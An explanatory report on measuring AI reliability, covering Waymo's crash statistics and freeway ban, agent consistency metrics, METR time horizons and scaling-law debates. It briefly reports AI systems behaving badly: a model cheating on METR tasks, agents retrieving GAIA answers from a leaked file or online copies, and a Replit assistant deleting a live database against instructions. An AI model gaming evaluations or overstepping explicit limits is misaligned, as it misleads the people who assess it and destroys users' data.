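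*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others based their calculations on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for records with between zero and ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the exact formula. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had made the same argument about aircraft more than two decades earlier.

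In 2016 the largest driverless programme, Google's, had covered 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, so human drivers must have been expected to have roughly 1,025 and Waymo must have had roughly 185. Chance might move a count of 185 by about 27 either way, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%.

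Waymo reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 55, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck can't plausibly explain that gap either. If the human benchmark is sound, the record shows that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do in the places where the cars operate.

The benchmark is the weaker part of the argument. Crash risk varies with where and when people drive. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite a study of a driverless service in San Francisco. In early testing, the cars drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch they moved into busier districts, where the crash rate expected of human drivers on the same routes was more than 30% above the county average. Using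 the county average throughout would have overstated the cars' safety relative to human drivers during early testing and understated it after the launch.

Scanlon and his co-authors all work for Waymo, which produced the analysis. They acknowledge that consensus needs independent studies, and point out that the crash reports required by federal regulators don't include mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate unless the company publishes its mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's research has been peer reviewed and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

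The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The institute found that crash rates were 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). These are rates for crashes, so they can't be compared directly with Waymo's 82% figure for injury crashes, but they support the direction of its claim. Because the results vary so much between cities, an average may not hold in a new place.

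There is much less evidence on deaths. At the 2024 American rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths in the distance Waymo had covered. The zero-failure test at that rate requires 250 million miles. Waymo has now driven farther than that, but it would pass only with no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to 395 million miles, and two would raise it to 525 million. Waymo (2026) combined serious and fatal injuries in one category in its June analysis, so the headline reduction doesn't show whether deaths fell. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city driving, because it includes motorways and country roads.

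### The freeway bar

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

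The company then suspended freeway rides across the country. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway service in California. Sataua (2026) compares the ban with the company's safety record in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, and the two can look contradictory.

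They are compatible because an injury count leaves out a car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody. A regulator still has to consider that error, since the next closure may have workers in it. The average also gives little information about freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. An earlier edition of Waymo's safety data used human crash rates for surface streets as its benchmark.

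For a rare situation, n is the number of times the cars have encountered it. To show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 freeway closures, Waymo would need a record of 2,995 closures handled correctly, and the total mileage doesn't show how many closures they have encountered. The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent, which they aren't. Cars running the same software may all make the same mistake at a closure, as three did on Highway 101, whereas human drivers would each decide separately. A thousand trips past one set of cones are therefore much weaker evidence than trips past a thousand different sets.

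### New versions and changing conditions

A clean test record applies only to the version tested. Developers usually respond to a failure by changing the system, and a change that fixes one fault may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, so the only direct evidence that a fix worked is a long period of use without trouble. Waymo's cars, for example, kept entering closed construction zones after the company had taken corrective measures. Retraining a neural network is a more drastic change than editing a few lines of code, because it can alter every weight.

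Earlier successes count for something, but less than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has met its target in all n of its previous uses. For someone who starts with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product also meets the target is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten good releases this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh falls short. That is reassuring for a photo app but not for a system that detects collapsed lungs. The formula also assumes that the same process produced every release, so the count should arguably restart when a supplier switches to a new kind of network.

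Distribution shift can make a valid test out of date even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an improved version of the hospital's system misses 0.5% of urgent findings on the old scanners and 5% on a new portable one. While the portable scanner takes a tenth of the urgent cases, the overall miss rate is 0.95%, just inside the limit of 1 in 100. If its share rises to three tenths, the rate becomes 1.85%, which exceeds the limit. Testing each scanner separately would have exposed the risk at the start, but would have required 299 urgent cases per scanner.

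Kalra and Paddock expected this kind of uncertainty to remain no matter what developers did before release. They recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. California's permit works roughly this way, because the state could stop allowing driving on freeways but still allow it on city streets.

A hospital can do the same on a small scale by extending the system's duties as error-free cases accumulate and cutting them back after a change. Frequent updates may make this impossible, though. The hospital sees about 167 urgent findings a month, so it needs nearly two months to collect 299 new ones. If the supplier releases a new version every month, the hospital will never finish testing one version on new patients before the next replaces it.

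## Measuring how dependably AI agents behave

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a customer database, to carry out a task in many steps. It may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at the same task on another. Its mistakes can also be actions, such as refunding the wrong customer. An accuracy figure from a single round of testing does not show how consistently the agent succeeds or what its mistakes do.

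### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents handle refund requests for an airline, and each succeeds 90% of the time. The first always fails on requests involving two currencies, which make up a tenth of the total, and always gets the rest right. The second fails at random, with a 10% chance of error each time it runs any request. A tester who runs each request only once can't tell the two agents apart.

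Running each request five times shows the difference between the two agents. The first agent passes 90% of requests on all five runs, while the second passes only 0.9⁵, or 59%. The airline can avoid the first agent's failures by sending two-currency requests to its staff, but it has no similar way to avoid the second agent's failures.

Researchers use pass^k for the share of tasks that an agent passes on all of k runs, and pass@k for the share that it passes at least once in k runs. The second agent's pass@5 is 99.999%, compared with 90% for the first agent. Pass@k suits work in which someone can pick out a successful attempt, such as writing code that comes with automatic tests. It is the wrong measure for refunds, because the first attempt moves the money.

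### Errors that build up over many steps

The same arithmetic applies within a task. If an agent gets each step right with probability s, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability sⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 49.5% of 70-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

This assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. But agents often notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent repaired half of its errors, its chance of success would fall to 50% at about step 138 instead of step 69.

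Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. An agent that gets one step in ten wrong in a tenth of its tasks, and makes no errors in the others, averages 99% per step and would complete about 90% of 70-step tasks. The formula can also overestimate success, because a step that is easy when tested alone may be harder at the end of a long task, when the agent has more to keep track of. A per-step success rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing whole tasks.

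### Twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues, whose four concerns from safety-critical engineering appeared in the first section, turned them into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Measure | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure on repeated runs of one task |
| | Mix of actions | How often the agent takes each type of action, from run to run |
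| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions, from run to run |
| | Resources | Cost, time and other usage, from run to run |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without simulated tool failures |
| | Environment | Accuracy before and after changes such as reordered data fields |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on original and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
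| | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures |
| | Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they happen |

For outcome consistency, the researchers run each of T tasks several times, record the success rate p̂ₜ for each task, and compute

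C = (1/T) · Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds in exactly half its runs. The first refund agent scores 1, and the second would average about 0.71 over five runs. Because failing every time counts as consistent, the score is only useful alongside accuracy. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, a table of results from one of the benchmarks, the agent ranked first is only 34.7% accurate.

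To measure calibration, they sort the N results into groups by stated confidence. In each group b, which has n_b results, they take the gap between the average confidence c̄_b and the actual success rate ȳ_b:

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

If every success is paired with every failure, discrimination is the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. This is the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray studies, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and states 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but staff cannot use its confidence to tell which tenth of the tasks to check.

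The safety score combines compliance and harm severity:

R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

The first bracket is the share of tasks with a violation, and the second is the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits either one severe violation or four minor ones in 100 tasks scores 0.99.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. It leaves safety out.

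### Small gains in reliability

The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions, then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

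The February 2026 version of the paper covered 14 models released over 18 months and found that accuracy had risen substantially while reliability had improved only modestly. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning covers 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including four that came out after the first round of tests: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, reliability again rose a little on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

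Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. When tools failed, 12 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Agents lost between 4% and 24% of their accuracy when the instructions were reworded, which for most was a larger drop than tool failures caused. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" may therefore get a different result.

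Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scores only 0.54 on discrimination, so its stated confidence hardly separates its successes from its failures. Staff who checked only the tasks it was unsure about would miss many of its errors.

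The consistency of AI agents has improved little. From run to run, agents tend to choose similar types of action but perform them in a different order, and the cost of a run varies widely. Recent models break fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds are still the most common violation.

Some numbers from the February version are out of date. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post announcing that version, reported outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The original formula mistakenly gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same outcome, so an agent that succeeded on four runs out of five scored no better than one that succeeded on three. It would have given the second refund agent 0.59 instead of 0.71. After the correction, scores on the dashboard range from 0.55 to 0.87.

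The researchers also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA tasks from a file that the test software had left accessible or from websites that host copies of the benchmark. For the final version, they blocked both routes and fixed a fault that had made the agent fail every task with a spreadsheet. The general finding stayed the same after these changes, which makes it more credible than the February numbers alone would.

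### How much depends on the method

The average hides large differences between the dimensions. Predictability rises from 0.43 for the lowest-ranked agent on the dashboard to 0.84 for the highest-ranked, while consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94. A buyer who cares mostly about knowing when to check the agent's work would therefore see a much larger improvement than one who needs the same result every time. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but the researchers advise looking at the individual measures.

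The paper leaves safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. It mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An agent could do this once in 100 tasks and still have a safety score of 0.99, so a separate limit on severe violations makes more sense. The main result doesn't depend on leaving safety out, though. If safety were included as a fourth equal part, the lowest and highest overall scores would be 0.71 and 0.90, about as far apart as before.

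A more serious problem is that two of the predictability measures depend on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe all twelve measures as independent of it. If an agent claims 100% confidence on every task, its calibration and Brier scores, as the paper defines them, both equal its accuracy. Those scores would rise as the agent became more accurate, even if it never learned to recognise an error. Some of the reported gain in calibration could therefore come from accuracy rising towards confidence that was always high. If so, the improvement in reliability that is separate from accuracy is even smaller than the paper reports.

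The confidence figures come from asking the agent to rate itself when it finishes. A poor score means these ratings are uninformative, but another method, such as comparing answers from several runs, might still find the errors.

τ-bench is also small. Its airline section had 50 tasks, and the researchers dropped 24 after other researchers found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. One task is now worth nearly four percentage points. By the zero-failure formula from the previous section, an agent that broke no rule in 26 independent tasks could still have a violation rate of up to 11%. Five runs of each task give more information about those 26 tasks but little about the airline's other requests. Dropping the faulty tasks was still right, because an agent that confidently gives the correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

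Other choices could shift the scores in ways that are harder to estimate. For each benchmark, the researchers used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They used a language model to judge safety violations. They also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' outputs where they could. Agents in ordinary use often run with it on, so they may be less consistent.

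In their post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy. They concede that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

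### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get harder. It pays skilled professionals to do well-defined tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time they take as the measure of difficulty. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it crosses 80%. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the agent itself usually takes much less.

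Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for recent models from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

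Agents can rank differently at 50% and 80% success rates. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of how success falls with length. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error for every minute of human work in a task. Its success rate then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

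S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the step-by-step arithmetic with minutes in place of steps. Setting S to 80% gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one. The 99% horizon should be 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

All six ratios in the table are well above the 3.1 that Ord's model predicts. The individual estimates are rough (the 95% range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours), and because METR used the same set of tasks throughout, a peculiarity of that set could bias every ratio in the same direction. METR has also published evidence that is harder to reconcile with one failure rate for all tasks. GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.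 Under Ord's model, with six runs per task, it should have passed every run on at most 7% of those tasks and failed every run on at most 5%.

GPT-5 therefore behaved partly like the first refund agent, in that it could do some tasks but not others. The model might still hold for individual tasks, if each had its own failure rate. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would make average success fall quickly at first and then more slowly, which would also explain ratios above 3.1.

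The choice of curve matters most at the success rates that high-stakes uses require. For the early Mythos Preview, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 15 minutes. Extending METR's type of curve through the table's two horizons gives about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

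METR measures 50% and 80% horizons, and expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace. The 50% horizon has recently doubled about every 129 days. If that pace continues and the 80% horizon stays six times shorter, it will reach any given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon does. This is more encouraging than the slow gains that Rabanser and colleagues found, but they mainly measured how agents fail rather than how often agents succeed, which is what METR measures.

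### Cheating and real work

The newest models are harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. METR (2026) put its 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are discarded and more than 270 hours if they count as success. METR didn't consider any of them robust. The first figure is the most relevant to an organisation deciding whether to rely on an agent, since a result obtained by cheating isn't the work it asked for.

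On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

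Results on real work are also weaker. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam based the comparison on the specific models in use, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

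The size of the gap is uncertain, because Naam converted scores on a general index of AI capability into METR horizons, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Its direction is plausible, since METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. The research group Epoch AI also tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra…*, reports that none met the group's standard for employees.

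## Judging whether larger models will remove the errors

When a deep learning system fails to meet its target, the supplier may offer a larger model. The effect of size is best documented in language models, whose prediction error has fallen along a fairly smooth curve as developers added computing power. That curve does not predict a hospital's future miss rate, and much of the dispute over scaling is about what else can be inferred from it.

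### The scaling laws

Loss is a language model's average error in predicting text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with a four-word sentence. The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next one, and the loss depends only on the probability it gave to the word that really came next. For a text of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

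L = −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token i. A token predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum, one given a 50% chance adds 0.69 and one given a 1% chance adds 4.6. Researchers also call L the log-perplexity.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss follows a power law in the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing power used in training, as long as the other two don't hold the model back. For computing power C, the law is

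L(C) = (C₀/C)^α

where C₀ is a constant and the exponent α is about 0.05. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply C by 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, which is about a million. Ten times more computing power lowers the loss by 11%, and the next tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law. The law would fail only if a larger model's loss came out above the predicted line.

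Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, fitted a more detailed formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect model. The 2020 paper recommended using most of any extra computing power to make models larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla also scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice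 exam.

Limited model size accounts for 0.08 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, and limited data accounts for 0.16. If the formula is right, an unlimited model size and unlimited data would together lower the loss by only 13%.

### Small changes in loss, large changes in ability

Test scores can jump even when a model's loss falls slowly, partly because many tests give credit only for a complete answer. If an answer needs 50 correct tokens in a row, raising the success rate per token from 95% to 99% increases the chance of a correct answer from 8% to 61%.

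Average loss also hides changes in the tokens that matter most. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a piece of reasoning works. Raising the model's probability for those tokens from 1% to 90% lowers its average loss by only ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045. That drop would be too small to notice on a chart, yet the model would go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding.

For the same reason, loss does not measure how often a model makes errors that matter in use. Loss rises when a model expects "big" where the author wrote "large", which harms nobody, while a wrong digit in a drug dose is only one token among thousands. In an extreme case from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is otherwise.

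People who say that scaling has stalled may mean any of three things:

- pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, gives diminishing returns
- capability has stopped rising
- reliability has stopped rising

Each needs its own evidence, and the public argument has often used evidence for one to support another.

### From Marcus's essay to GPT-5

Gary Marcus made the best-known case against relying on scale in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He tolerated errors in his phone's photo search, which sometimes missed pictures of rabbits or confused his two children's baby photos, but in radiology or driving, one error can kill someone. He considered deep learning especially weak on outliers, cases that differ substantially from the training data. In his example, a Tesla in self-driving mode recognised neither a person in the middle of a road nor the stop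 sign they were holding up, so the driver had to take over.

Marcus doubted that scale would remove the errors, because the measured improvement was in next-word prediction, which he distinguished from comprehension. He also compared the scaling laws to Moore's law in computer chips, an observed trend that held for decades and then arguably slowed. He wrote that larger models were already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and that Google researchers had found that size made them more fluent but no more trustworthy. He wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation, which follows explicit rules as ordinary software does. In a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep learning entries three to one.

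The first replies were mostly mockery. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joking that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic".

GPT-4 was better evidence against the suggestion that progress on reasoning was already running out. It scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, according to Understanding AI, up from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020. But an average score on a multiple-choice test has little bearing on the argument about outliers and single fatal errors.

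In March 2024, Marcus graded his own essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental* and found nearly all of it still true. He would only have softened the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all. His claim that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout is now out of date, since Waymo runs a large commercial service. But Waymo's cars also depend on detailed maps and several kinds of sensor, so they are a poor test of what scale alone can do.

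Industry figures began to voice the same doubts in November 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another AI company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The investor Marc Andreessen thought models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed out that scaling laws are empirical observations, not physical laws. At the NeurIPS conference that December, Sutskever explained that computing power keeps growing, but there is only one internet to train on. He expected pretraining in its existing form to end and named agents, synthetic data and more computing when a model answers as possible successors.

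Altman replied that there was no wall. The news reports rarely made clear which of two problems the companies had. Their models' losses might have been higher than the scaling law predicted, which would mean the law had failed. Or the losses might have fallen as predicted, but the models gained less useful ability than people hoped, which is closer to what Marcus had warned about.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Many users were disappointed, some asked for an older model back, and Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". But METR found that its 50% time horizon was the longest yet and continued the existing trend. GPT-5 was also a weak test of scale because, by Epoch AI's estimate, it took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5.

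### Capability kept rising

Model capability is still rising. On Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark of difficult mathematics, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The revision means the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but it can't account for a difference that large.

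Models also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution to many problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that many people consider the hypothesis the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics.

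Broader measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in writing before they answer. The faster growth began about two months before the reports of a slowdown. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four capability measures.

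Some of the apparent stall came from the tests. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, but the test left little room for a larger gain. Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so even a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%.

### Pretraining slowed, then sped up

Until recently, outsiders could only guess at the losses of the companies' models. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed it as a common measure for safety rules. Under his proposal, laboratories would agree on limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits of this general kind, according to *OpenAI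 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

The published log-perplexity figures partly support the people who saw a slowdown in 2024. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5.

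A flat stretch is evidence against scaling only if the company was scaling at the time. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the flat years reflect engineering trouble at one company, and the steep fall since February may not last either. This explanation fits the timing but relies on outsiders' accounts of what happened inside OpenAI.

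The steep part of the curve may also be partly due to how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI tested its models on a small held-out sample of its own code, and newer models get more training on code. Toby Ord, whose half-life model of agents appeared in the previous section, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Some evidence points the other way. Ivanov calculated perplexities for open-weight models, which anyone can download, on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and the results for the three correlated strongly. Anthropic's loss curve, published on December 4, also falls over time.

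Much of the one-year fall from 0.90 to 0.74 on OpenAI's code sample more likely came from better data and training methods than from larger models. If the 2020 exponent applied to that sample, which nobody has shown, the fall would have taken about 50 times more computing power. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief architect, says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, less than people tend to assume.

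### What reinforcement learning and answer time added

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer, and he replied to Pachocki with his own company's data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for useful or correct outputs. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

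| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though it predicts text only about as well. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses. For these models, what happened after pretraining raised scores more than better pretraining did, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from the extra computing that reasoning models do when they answer.

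OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) partly separates the gains from training from the gains from computation at answer time. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each, 83% when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. The rise from 12% to 74% combines the effects of reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it taught the model to do. The further rises to 83% and 93% come only from using more computation at answer time.

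Ivanov estimated how much models improve without better pretraining by fitting the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch's index to their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall. Better pretraining and other improvements therefore contributed about equally in this group. He isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading closed models.

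If roughly half of progress comes from outside pretraining, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace. Kaplan also objects that developers could shift their loss figures by changing the training mix or the test format, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be riskier. He would combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring.

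OpenAI's perplexity broke from its trend in 2026, but two capability indices did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

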